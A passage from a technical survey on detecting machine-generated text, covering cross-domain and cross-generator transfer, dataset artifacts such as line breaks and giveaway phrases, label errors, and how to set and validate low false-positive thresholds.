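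Some detectors do transfer to other benchmarks. The detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of ChatGPT's answers in HC3 at 1% FPR, averaged over HC3's five domains. But HC3 is somewhat similar to MAGE, which already contains Reddit explanations and text from OpenAI's models.

It can be hard to tell what has changed between two datasets. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models on HC3 and on their ELI5 collection. All five had AUROCs of at least 0.994 on the dataset they were trained on and did worse on the other. Moving from HC3 to ELI5 replaces ChatGPT with Mistral-7B, but it changes the domain less than it appears to, since 69% of the HC3 pairs came from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The new generator can't explain why RoBERTa flagged so many of the human answers in ELI5 as machine-written, since people wrote them. Length is one possible cause. Baidya and colleagues limited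 Mistral to 150 tokens and matched each human answer to a machine answer of similar length, so the human answers there should be fairly short. Differences like this come from how the datasets were built, and a grouped split wouldn't remove them.

El Attar and colleagues tested detectors on four new domains with text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Longformer's macro-F1 dropped from 0.907 to 0.703, while the linear classifier's fell only from 0.832 to 0.811. Their AUROCs fell by almost the same amount, to 0.892 and 0.883. Longformer could still rank the new texts about as well as the linear classifier, but its cut-off no longer suited those texts.

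### Adapting with a few labelled texts

Shen and colleagues tried to repair the loss on new domains by giving the detector ten human and ten machine texts from the held-out domain. To make so few examples count, they first trained the detector to adapt quickly, a technique called meta-learning. One round of it goes like this:

1. Pick some of the nine training domains and draw ten texts per label from each.
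2. For each domain, take three small update steps on those texts.
3. Measure the loss on other texts from the same domain.
4. Move the starting weights in a direction that should make the next three steps more effective.

After 2,000 rounds, the detector takes the same three steps on the 20 texts from the new domain. The method updates only some small added matrices and the output layer, which together have about 0.7% as many weights as the full model.

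Adaptation raised the average TPR at 1% FPR from 58.8% to 62.5%, with gains in seven domains and losses in three. Shen and colleagues then combined the two detectors. If *p* is the ordinary detector's score and *q* the adapted one's, the combined score is

*w* *p* + (1 − *w*) *q*, with *w* = 2 |*p* − 0.5|.

The ordinary detector thus gets more weight when its score is more extreme. The average TPR rose to 69.0%. AUROC improved in all ten domains and TPR in nine, with the largest gain on WritingPrompts, from 55.2% to 83.2%. Shen and colleagues chose this formula because it did best among several they tried on the same ten domains, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

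The formula does not correct the scores of human texts that the ordinary detector confidently mistakes for machine text. If the ordinary detector scores a human text at 0.95, *w* is 0.9, and the combined score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 even if the adapted detector gives the text 0. All 3,019 of these human texts would still count as machine text at a cut-off of 0.5. The formula does improve the ranking, because the adapted detector can reorder texts whose ordinary scores are nearly identical. To benefit from the better ranking, a user has to set a new threshold on human texts from the new domain.

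More labelled data can improve accuracy on a new domain. On FAID, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 72.7% when the domain changed to essays for the IELTS English test, then rose to 91.5% after further training on validation essays from that domain. If the validation and test essays answer some of the same questions, shared sources could account for part of the recovery.

### A new generator

*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026) kept the domains fixed and changed the generator. David fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on human text and the output of one model at a time, using scientific articles, news and stories. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, averaged over ten training runs.

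| Trained on | Tested on GPT-3.5 | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on GPT-4.1 | Tested on o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

A detector trained on text from GPT-3.5 (March 2023) caught only 22% of the text from o4-mini, released two years later. A detector trained on o4-mini text caught 56% of the GPT-3.5 text, although the o4-mini dataset had 800 texts per domain, compared with about 4,000 for GPT-3.5. The o4-mini detector did almost as well on text from GPT-4.1, which came out the same month as o4-mini, as on o4-mini text.

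In David's results for Anthropic's models, training a detector on the newer model didn't make it reliable on the older one. A detector trained on Claude 4 Sonnet caught 96% of that model's text but 48% of Claude 3 Opus's. One trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 85% of that model's text and 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. David describes the data split as stratified and doesn't mention grouping, so shared sources may have influenced all of these figures.

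Holding out a generator doesn't by itself hold out sources. Suppose GPT-4o and o4-mini both answer the question about banning cars, and a developer trains on the first answer and tests on the second. The two texts share a source and a label, so a detector could use their shared content to classify the second correctly. The developer would then overestimate how well the detector handles new generators.

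Other experiments found much smaller effects. Shen and colleagues trained their peer-review detector on text from three generators, and it also beat Anchor on the two that were missing from training, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. FAID's test sets allow the clearest separation, because they change the domain and the generators independently. RoBERTa's three-way accuracy was as follows:

| | Familiar generators | New generators |
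|---|---|---|
| Theses and abstracts (familiar) | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| IELTS essays (new domain) | 72.7% | 67.7% |

Detection performance fell by 21 points between familiar domains and the new one when the text came from familiar generators, and by 25 points when it came from new generators. Switching from familiar to new generators lowered performance by one point in familiar domains and five in the new domain. The familiar generators were from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families, and the new ones were Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

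The variety of the training text may explain why FAID's result is so much milder than David's. A detector trained on one generator can rely on patterns specific to that model, while one trained on four families does better by using patterns the families share. The measures also differ, since FAID's accuracy includes human texts, which don't get harder to classify when the generator changes, whereas David's TPR counts only machine texts, at a strict threshold.

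In El Attar and colleagues' experiments, the linear classifier's macro-F1 averaged 0.741 when it trained and tested on the same family of generators, and 0.624 when it trained on all the other families and tested on the one left out. The effect varied by family. The score for EleutherAI's models fell from 0.881 to 0.527, but the score for OpenAI's rose from 0.555 to 0.610, so training on other companies' models worked better for detecting OpenAI's text than training on OpenAI's own.

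New generators and new domains also tend to cause different errors. A new generator doesn't change the scores of human texts, so at a fixed threshold it affects only the TPR. Zu and colleagues' essay detectors, for example, missed many more essays from an unfamiliar generator without flagging more human ones. A new domain changes the human texts as well, and in the MAGE experiment nearly all the confident errors were false positives. A detector is therefore more dangerous to students when its training data lacks their kind of writing than when it lacks text from the latest model.

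### A new way of prompting

A generator can write differently when the prompt changes. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tested this in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, with 12,000 human texts and 504,000 machine texts from four domains: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Each of seven generators wrote six counterparts to every human text, one for each kind of prompt. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, on every combination of prompt, generator and domain, and then changed one of the three at a time.

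Accuracy was nearly perfect when the test conditions matched the training conditions. Xia and colleagues sampled and split the human texts, then matched each machine text to its human counterpart. If each pair stayed in the same split, the test texts came from sources absent from the training set, and the result is another sign that a new source alone lowers accuracy little.

Most changes of prompt made little difference to accuracy, except for a prompt that included three human texts from the same domain as examples. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when detectors trained on text from the other prompts were tested on text from this one, and also when the training and test sets were swapped. A plausible reason is that the examples lead the generator to imitate human style more closely. A student who pastes in a few old essays and asks for another in the same style is using a similar prompt.

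Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama, but detectors transferred fairly well between most other pairs of generators. Again, changing the domain lowered accuracy the most. Detectors trained on abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news, where guessing would give 50%, although those trained on reviews or answers did better.

To look for an explanation, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, and checked whether larger shifts in a feature went with lower accuracy. For new generators, many of these correlations remained significant after correcting for the number of features tested. With the multilingual RoBERTa, the strongest correlation was 0.385, for the pronoun "it". For new domains, no single feature remained significant after the correction, including abstracts' heavy use of the passive voice, which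 had initially looked like a promising explanation.

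## Dataset flaws that grouped cross-validation does not remove

Leakage comes from links between specific test and training texts, such as two answers to the same question, and grouped folds remove those links. An artifact is a feature that separates the labels only because of how someone assembled the dataset. It marks one label in every group, so a detector can learn it from the training groups and use it on new ones, however the developer splits the data.

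Suppose a dataset has 1,000 essay questions, each with one human and one machine answer. The developer copied the human answers from PDFs, which left a line break after every dozen words, and saved the machine answers straight from the generator, without line breaks. A program that only checks for line breaks classifies every text correctly, so it scores 100% in every fold of cross-validation grouped by question. If students then type their essays into a web form that adds no line breaks, the program flags every essay as machine-written.

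The artifact differs between the labels in the same way in every group, so it belongs to the style term in the earlier model of a text as style, content and noise. The 100% is a correct estimate for new questions whose answers are collected in the same way, but it doesn't apply to the students' essays, which are collected differently.

### Line breaks in arXiv abstracts

Voznyuk and Grabovoy found almost exactly this flaw in published benchmarks. They examined ten sets of scientific texts from six resources, though six of the sets derive from one collection, M4, so they aren't independent. For each set, they fitted a logistic regression to 27 surface features, such as text length, average word length and the rates of commas, digits and line breaks. None of the features records which words a text contains.

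Four of the 27 features measure formatting: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotes and long dashes. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested these four alone. In addition, they refitted the full classifier after replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones.

| Texts | Macro-F1, 27 features | Macro-F1, normalized format | AUROC, four formatting features |
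|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 |
| COLING 2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
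| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The human arXiv abstracts kept their source's line breaks, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the generators returned each abstract as one block. In the M4 and SemEval-2024 sets, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with 2.2% and 2.0% of the machine abstracts, respectively. A program that only checks for a double space would be about 99% accurate on the SemEval-2024 set. The COLING 2025 set no longer has the double spaces, but 90.6% of its human abstracts contain line breaks, compared with 26.3% of its machine abstracts.

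In the other seven sets, normalizing hardly changed the score, so the classifier was using something else. For GPABench2 and CHEAT, it was mainly average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference in style. That seems fair, but ChatGPT wrote all the machine text in those sets, and another generator might use words of a different average length.

### Re-wrapping a machine text

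A cue in the data doesn't prove that a detector uses it. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the format of machine texts without changing any letters or digits:

1. Measure the line lengths, double spaces, curly quotes and dashes of the human texts in a set, and do the same for the machine texts.
2. Take a machine text, normalize it, and then impose the human formatting on it.
3. As a placebo, normalize the same text and impose the machine formatting instead.
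4. Among the machine texts that the detector originally caught, count how many it now misses after each edit, and subtract the placebo's share from the other.

The placebo is necessary because a detector might react to any reformatting.

They tried this on three public detectors, none trained on these benchmarks. On the arXiv sets, the human formatting reversed 42–58% of the correct "machine" verdicts of Guo and colleagues' HC3 detector, after subtracting the placebo. For OpenAI's GPT-2 detector the figure was 23–35%. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27% for reversed decisions at one public detector, but in the results that range is the HC3 detector's average drop in score.)

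The large percentages apply to fairly few texts, because these detectors were already weak. The HC3 detector caught 183 of the 500 machine abstracts from M4, and with human formatting it missed about 106 more of those than with the placebo. The average drop in score over all 500 is a safer measure, because the texts a weak detector catches might be unusually sensitive to reformatting. That drop was 0.27 for the HC3 detector on M4. For the third detector, RADAR, which its developers trained against a paraphrasing model, the average drop over the arXiv sets was practically zero.

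The IDMGSP introductions make a good control because they have the opposite artifact, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones. With these texts, the human formatting reversed only 7.9% of the HC3 detector's correct verdicts, while the machine formatting reversed 41.8%. The detector was evidently responding to the line breaks themselves.

When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human texts the machine formatting, at most 2% of any detector's correct verdicts changed. So for these three detectors, line breaks help machine text evade detection, but their absence rarely gets a human writer flagged.

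### Normalizing the format before training

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on each of the ten sets and tested them on that set and on the other nine. The table gives the average macro-F1.

| Training and split | RoBERTa, same set | RoBERTa, other sets | DeBERTa, same set | DeBERTa, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.986 | 0.666 | 0.884 | 0.653 |
| Near-duplicates grouped | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.878 | 0.649 |
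| Grouped and normalized | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.878 | 0.651 |

Grouping lowered RoBERTa's score by 0.005, and normalizing lowered it by another 0.074. Some of the datasets have many duplicates (M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, once per generator), but removing the overlap did not remove the artifact. The groups contained only near-duplicates, so an abstract and a machine version written from its title could still be on different sides of the split.

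DeBERTa's results didn't change with normalization because its tokenizer already discards line breaks and repeated spaces. On the three arXiv sets with near-duplicates grouped, RoBERTa scored 0.995–0.997 and DeBERTa only 0.687–0.773. The main difference is that RoBERTa receives line breaks as input, so comparing the two on these benchmarks would mislead someone into thinking RoBERTa is a much better detector.

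Normalization narrowed RoBERTa's gap between familiar and unfamiliar sets from 0.320 to 0.216, but mostly by lowering the score on familiar sets. The score on unfamiliar sets rose by just 0.030. The gain was much larger where the artifact had been strongest. RoBERTa trained on unnormalized arXiv abstracts scored 0.333 on each of four benchmarks from outside the M4 family, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same label. With normalized training text, the average rose to 0.652, which is still poor, so line breaks weren't the only problem.

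An earlier study, *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024), found signs of the same problem. It estimated that punctuation and whitespace were among the features that contributed most to the verdicts of a RoBERTa detector trained on arXiv text.

### Giveaway phrases and wrong labels in DetectRL

The wording of the texts can also contain artifacts. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a benchmark with texts from four generators. They read a sample of the machine texts, wrote search patterns for the oddities they noticed, and ran the patterns on all 56,000. The patterns matched 98.5% of the texts by Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model. Nearly all of those began with a phrase like "Here is" to introduce the abstract or review. About 30% of the texts by Google's PaLM matched, 14% of those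 by Llama 2 and 2% of those by ChatGPT. The PaLM texts included 1,703 refusals to do the task. Some matches are false alarms because a few patterns match ordinary words such as "abstract".

Dingfelder and Riess trained one RoBERTa detector on the original Claude texts and another on cleaned ones. They then added the sentence "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" to the start of 560 human texts. The first detector flagged 492 of them (88%) as machine-written, and the second flagged 16 (3%). Without the added sentence, the first detector was 99.9% accurate on human and machine text together, so its test score did not reveal the flaw. The result shows that a few words can outweigh everything else in a text, although a student is unlikely to begin an essay with that sentence.

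However, cleaning didn't help the detector with new kinds of text. Dingfelder and Riess trained it on Claude's arXiv abstracts and tested it on other domains and generators. The AUROC was 0.878 with the original training texts, and 0.846 or 0.854 with cleaned ones, depending on whether the test texts were cleaned too.

A second flaw in DetectRL is that some machine text is labelled human. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, report that in one of DetectRL's prepared evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contain machine text, as do 10,847 of the 32,574 in the corresponding training set. They confirmed this by tracing the records to the source corpus and by comparing three-character sequences. The labels in the source corpus are correct, so the error probably arose when someone built the splits.

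Wrong labels of this kind make a good detector look bad, and grouping can't correct the resulting figures. A perfect detector would flag all 336 mislabelled texts, for an apparent FPR of 33%. If its scores for machine texts differed only by random variation, its AUROC would be 0.83, because a third of the "human" texts would really be machine text, and it would rank a correctly labelled machine text above one of these only half the time. Its TPR at 1% FPR would be about 3%, because a threshold high enough to flag only ten of the 336 would flag about the same share of the correctly labelled machine texts.

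### RAID and the COLING 2025 cross-domain task

RAID also has both a grouped test set and artifacts. It contains about 2,000 human texts from each of eight domains, along with counterparts written by 11 generators. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at COLING 2025 whose test set contained 200 of the human texts per domain and all the machine texts based on them. Each human text was in the same split as its counterparts, but every domain and generator in the test set was also in the training data.

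The two best teams caught 99.4% and 99.3% of the machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. Afterwards, the organizers found that human abstracts had regular line breaks and generated ones didn't. Generated recipes had numbered steps, while human recipes were in paragraphs. The organizers removed the most obvious cases and trained RoBERTa-base on both versions of the data. Its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. The paper doesn't name the measure, but if these are percentages of texts classified correctly, errors rose by about 40%.

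The organizers say they don't yet know whether artifacts explain the top scores. Pangram, which came second, normalized all text before scoring it, so irregular spacing probably contributed little to its 99.3% score. But the normalization could have left numbered steps in the text.

### Formatting that comes from the generator

The line breaks in human abstracts come from how someone collected the abstracts. The generator itself produces the numbered steps in recipes, so it is less clear that a detector should ignore them.

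Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this with peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences. The reviews appear to come from the collection on which Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa was nearly perfect. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Gemma 2, and used sparse autoencoders to break its internal activity into thousands of features. Another model described what each feature responded to, and a simple classifier then used the features with reliable descriptions.

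Some of the most useful features detected small details of the text. One detected double colons after bold headings and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by humans. Another detected a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop and was active in 45,779 human reviews but only 30 machine ones. Others detected wording, such as "seems" in an opinion about the paper, which was typical of human reviews. Every classifier trained on these reviews was close to perfect, even one that used only grammar and punctuation. Shen and colleagues' result is therefore less impressive than it looked, because the reviews are easy to separate without a deep grasp of style.

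Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit may be legitimate evidence if machine text consistently has it across contexts. This argument is sound for a conference that receives reviews in their original format from the same generators. It is weaker for essays, because a word processor may convert headings, a student can delete them, and the next model may format its answers differently. A developer could report accuracy with and without formatting features, so that an instructor can see how much of the accuracy depends on formatting that may not reach the detector.

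### Broader surveys

Two other studies suggest that many benchmarks contain artifacts, but their evidence is less direct. For *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 linguistic features, including the number of paragraphs and grammatical mistakes. On PAN, a 2025 benchmark of essays, news and fiction, the best classifier had an F1 score of 97.3%. The score of one classifier, XGBoost, fell from 96.9% on PAN to 67.2% on the COLING 2025 data. Pudasaini and colleagues attribute drops like this to cues specific to each dataset.

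Their own figures suggest that much of the drop has another cause. A support vector machine trained on PAN scored 76.6% on the COLING data, and one trained on the COLING data itself scored 76.8%, so the COLING data were harder for that classifier regardless of which set it was trained on. XGBoost trained on PAN did score about 11 points lower than XGBoost trained on the COLING data, which could be due to artifacts or to real differences in genre and generator.

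Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, compared 18 datasets. A fine-tuned detector's F1 scores ranged from 0.765 to 0.998, with the highest on HC3. They also calculated several quality statistics. For one of these, they replaced many of the words with synonyms and measured how far this moved human and machine texts in a language model's internal representation. If one kind of text moved much farther than the other, that counted against the dataset. They concluded that every dataset failed at least one of their tests.

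These statistics can't distinguish an artifact from a real difference between human and machine writing, and the survey sets no clear threshold for passing. The Russian collection RuATD did worst on both the synonym test and a similar test with shuffled sentences, yet it was the hardest of the 18 datasets for the detector. A bad statistic is a reason to inspect a dataset, but it alone doesn't mean a detector's score is inflated.

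### Why the audits disagree

Normalizing the arXiv abstracts nearly doubled RoBERTa's score on outside benchmarks. Cleaning DetectRL brought no improvement on new domains, and cleaning RAID lowered the score by three points. All three experiments used RoBERTa, so the tokenizer doesn't explain why the results differ.

The RAID figure, by contrast, measures the loss within one benchmark. The comparable loss in Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiments was about 7 points averaged over the ten sets and 22.5 points on the arXiv sets. The RAID organizers describe artifacts in only two of eight domains, so a small average loss is unsurprising.

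DetectRL is more puzzling, because the giveaway phrases marked Claude's texts almost as completely as double spaces marked the human arXiv abstracts. The most likely explanation is that Claude's abstracts also differed from human ones in other, fairly obvious ways, which the detector learned along with the phrases. On the arXiv sets, RoBERTa scored only about 0.77 without line breaks, so the remaining differences were hard to find, and a detector that could use the line breaks gained little by learning the other differences. If this explanation is right, an artifact does the most damage when the texts are otherwise hard to tell apart, but one experiment on one generator's abstracts is weak evidence for that.

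### Checks on a dataset

The easiest check is to fit a simple classifier to surface features, using the same grouped folds as for the detector. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the developer should look at each feature separately to find the cause. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten sets, the simple classifier's score correlated strongly with how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting (rank correlation 0.94). The score didn't predict how badly detectors trained on a set would do on other data, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalize.

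Formatting differences are easy to remove. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues recommend a public script that standardizes characters, whitespace and capitalization, so that everyone can apply it to their own training data. The developer should also run the script on texts in real use, or they will contain formatting that was absent from the training data. Length must be handled separately. Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Giving less weight to training texts that the surface classifier gets right is a poor substitute for normalization. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried it, RoBERTa did worse on both familiar and unfamiliar sets, because almost every arXiv abstract lost its weight.

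Surface features would miss many giveaway phrases, so the developer also has to read some of the machine texts. Listing the most common opening words for each label would have exposed "Here is" in minutes. Dingfelder and Riess deleted refusals and cut the giveaway sentence from other texts. Their patterns sometimes removed too much or too little, so they looked for texts that had become suspiciously short or that a detector trained on the original data still scored as almost certainly machine-written. The developer can then test whether the detector still depends on the phrase by adding it to human texts, as they did.

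To check the labels, the developer can trace every record to its original source and publish how many don't match. Shill and Nandi's sampling program repeats their character comparison on every run and rejects the sample if a human text looks more like its machine counterpart. Checking labels requires a record of where each text came from, which the developer needs for grouping anyway.

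## How a conservative threshold is set and what it does to reported accuracy

A detector labels a text as machine-written when its score passes a threshold. The threshold is usually 0.5, where the network's outputs for "human" and "machine" are equal, but that point has no fixed relation to the false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts that the detector flags. To set a conservative threshold, the developer decides what FPR to allow, then finds the score that produces it.

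### Setting the threshold from out-of-fold scores

For an FPR of 1%, the procedure is:

1. Set aside some groups for a final test and a few more for checking the threshold. Run grouped cross-validation on the rest.
2. Sort the out-of-fold scores of the human texts and find the 99th percentile, the score that 1% of them exceed.
3. Train the final detector, check the threshold on the human texts kept for that purpose, correct it if necessary, and then fix it.
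4. Score the untouched test groups and report both the FPR and the TPR.

For *n* human texts and a target false-positive rate α, the safe threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up to a whole number and counted from the lowest score. With 1,000 texts and a 1% target, that is the 991st score. If a new human text is equally likely to land at any position among the 1,000, it exceeds the 991st score with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 texts, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of texts, so no valid 1% threshold is available.

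*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* uses a similar procedure, but with a separate pool of human texts instead of out-of-fold scores. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on abstracts from 3,164 papers and model-written versions of them, and kept 791 other papers for testing. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for 30,925 human abstracts from papers not used in training. A detector trained on rewrites by 23 model versions flagged an average of 0.8% of the human test abstracts over ten random splits of the papers.

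A 1% threshold holds the false-positive rate to about 1% only when one detector is used alone. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of the 23 versions, gave each its own 1% threshold, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the rate would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or 21%. Calibrating the 23 detectors jointly brought the rate back to about that of a single detector.

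Fixing the FPR also doesn't keep the TPR high, because the threshold is chosen using only human texts. At 1% FPR, a detector trained on rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a model that Meta released in August 2026, caught 97.4% of that model's rewrites, while one trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of them.

### Scores that give a false rate

Training texts are a poor basis for a threshold because training pushes the scores of the human texts among them towards 0. Suppose 99% of the human training texts score below 0.02, but only 93% of new human texts do. A threshold of 0.02 would then seem to have an FPR of 1% but would flag 7% of new human texts. Random folds can cause a milder version of this error. If the training set includes other human texts from the same source as a held-out human text, that text's score may be too low, and so may the threshold.

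Choosing the threshold on the test set causes a different problem. If a researcher picks the score that exactly 1% of the human test texts exceed, the FPR on that test is 1% by construction, so the test doesn't measure what the FPR would be on other texts. Many benchmark figures for TPR at 1% FPR use a threshold chosen this way, including those of Shen and colleagues, whose TPRs on new domains were far below what the AUROCs suggested. These figures are useful for comparing detectors, but a user would still have to find a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on their own texts.

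Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, show how much choosing a threshold with the test labels can raise reported accuracy. They compared their detector with 15 others, giving each rival the threshold that maximised its accuracy on the test set. OpenAI's old RoBERTa-base detector was 59.6% accurate with one threshold for all the texts and 81.8% with a separate threshold for each domain, although its scores were the same in both cases. Su and colleagues chose these thresholds to favour the rival detectors and say that neither version is feasible in practice. Each domain had at least 500 test texts, so luck can't account for most of the 22-point difference. The same score evidently means different things in different domains, and a user with labelled texts from each domain could recover some of the difference.

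The threshold needs a separate check on the final detector because the out-of-fold scores came from the fold detectors, which trained on less data. Suppose the threshold is 0.999, a gap of 6.9 between the network's two outputs. If the final detector produces slightly wider gaps, more human texts will exceed 0.999 even if it ranks all the texts in the same order. The difference is sometimes small, as it was for the refitted detector of Koshiba and Ida-Kimura. The pooled threshold is also worth checking on each fold separately, since one fold's detector may produce most of the scores above it.

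### A Kazakh detector before and after calibration

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh, which most commercial detectors don't support. The human texts were 3,811 passages published before ChatGPT, from an encyclopedia, news outlets, educational sites and other web pages. Ozaman fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on human passages and text from four generators. No cluster of related topics appeared in both the training and the test data. Ozaman used seven other clusters, with 391 human passages, only to set a 1% threshold.

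The detector ranked the test passages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998 for the familiar generators. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it still flagged one human passage in 13 as machine-written.

| Share of test passages flagged | Cut-off of 0.5 | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Machine text, four familiar generators | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Machine text, four new generators | 94.8% | 83.5% |
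| KazLLM only | 85.9% | 47.1% |
| Sherkala only | 85.3% | 62.7% |

Calibration removed about nine in ten false positives and hardly reduced detection of text from the familiar generators. Detection fell mostly for KazLLM and Sherkala, two of the new generators, which their developers adapted specially for Kazakh. Their passages must often have scored between 0.5 and the new threshold. The test set had only 85 and 75 passages from these two, so their figures are rough.

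Calibrating the threshold can't help a detector that ranks texts badly. Ozaman also tested five public detectors trained on English. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages and tended to score human text higher than machine text. With thresholds calibrated on Kazakh, none of the five caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

A strict threshold also makes results depend more on chance in training. Three mDeBERTa runs that differed only in their random seed caught between 89.3% and 99.8% of the text from familiar generators at the calibrated threshold. With training data that included passages in a different alphabet, the range was 32.4% to 99.7%. The highest-scoring human passages and much of the machine text score just below 1, so a small change in the threshold can make the detector miss many machine texts. Ozaman averaged the scores of three runs, which helped but didn't remove the variation.

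The 0.8% may not hold for students. The calibration passages, by chance, included no educational texts. When Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a sample of 52 human passages from the finished collection, only 33 were valid. Others were cut off or read like machine translation. Ozaman chose the final detector, which combines mDeBERTa with Binoculars, after seeing test results. It flagged 0.9% of the human test passages but 1.5% of the human passages in the seven calibration clusters, where each cluster's threshold came from the other six. Ozaman considers the higher figure less biased.

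### Accuracy and the share of correct flags

A conservative threshold can lower the accuracy that a developer reports while making the detector more useful. On the four new generators, switching from the cut-off of 0.5 to the calibrated threshold would lower the Kazakh detector's accuracy from about 94% to 91% in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. If only 5% of the texts were machine-written, the same switch would raise its accuracy from 92.5% to 98.4% and the share of its flags that are correct from 40% to 85%.

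That share is what an instructor with a flagged essay needs to know. With *p* for the share of machine texts among all the texts, it is

correct share of flags = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR).

The following table applies the formula to 10,000 texts, using the FPR of 0.56% and the TPR of 99.85% from the grant-abstract study.

| Machine texts | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Correct share of flags | Accuracy |
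|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 55 | 64% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 499 | 53 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 1,997 | 45 | 98% | 99.5% |

The accuracy hardly changes, but when 1% of the texts are machine-written, more than a third of the flags are wrong. A higher false positive rate makes this much worse. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of machine texts and passes 95% of human ones. If 1% of the texts are machine-written, only 16% of its flags are correct.

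When machine text is rare, the FPR matters more than the TPR. Suppose a stricter threshold lowered the first detector's FPR to 0.1% and its TPR to 90%. If 1% of texts were machine-written, the share of flags that were correct would rise from 64% to 90%. On a balanced benchmark, the same change would lower its accuracy from 99.6% to 95%, making the detector look worse.

### How many human texts a low rate needs

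If a detector produces no false positives on *n* independent human texts, the upper 95% bound on its FPR is about 3/*n*, not zero. This result is known as the rule of three. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A test with no false positives therefore needs about 300 human texts to support an FPR below 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%, however many machine texts it includes.

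A few false positives raise the upper bound on the true false-positive rate. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a rate of 0.02%. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the data are consistent with a true rate five times the measured one.

Setting a threshold also takes many texts, because a 99th percentile depends on the few highest scores. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested this with artificial scores. They drew 200 calibration sets of each of various sizes, set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on each set, and measured the threshold's true FPR.

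| Human texts used for calibration | Middle 95% of true FPRs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% | 0.93% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% | 0.94% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% | 1.03% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% | 1.00% |

The average FPR is close to 1% throughout, but a developer sets a threshold only once, and with 100 texts the FPR could easily be three times the target. For the 391 Kazakh passages, Ozaman gives an FPR range of 0.4% to 2.6%, with an average of 1.3%. Under the ranking rule above, the threshold would have been the 389th score, which gives an average FPR of 0.8%.

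These calculations assume independent texts, but several essays by one student are not independent. If the detector mistakes that student's plain, regular style for machine text in one essay, it will probably do so in the others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

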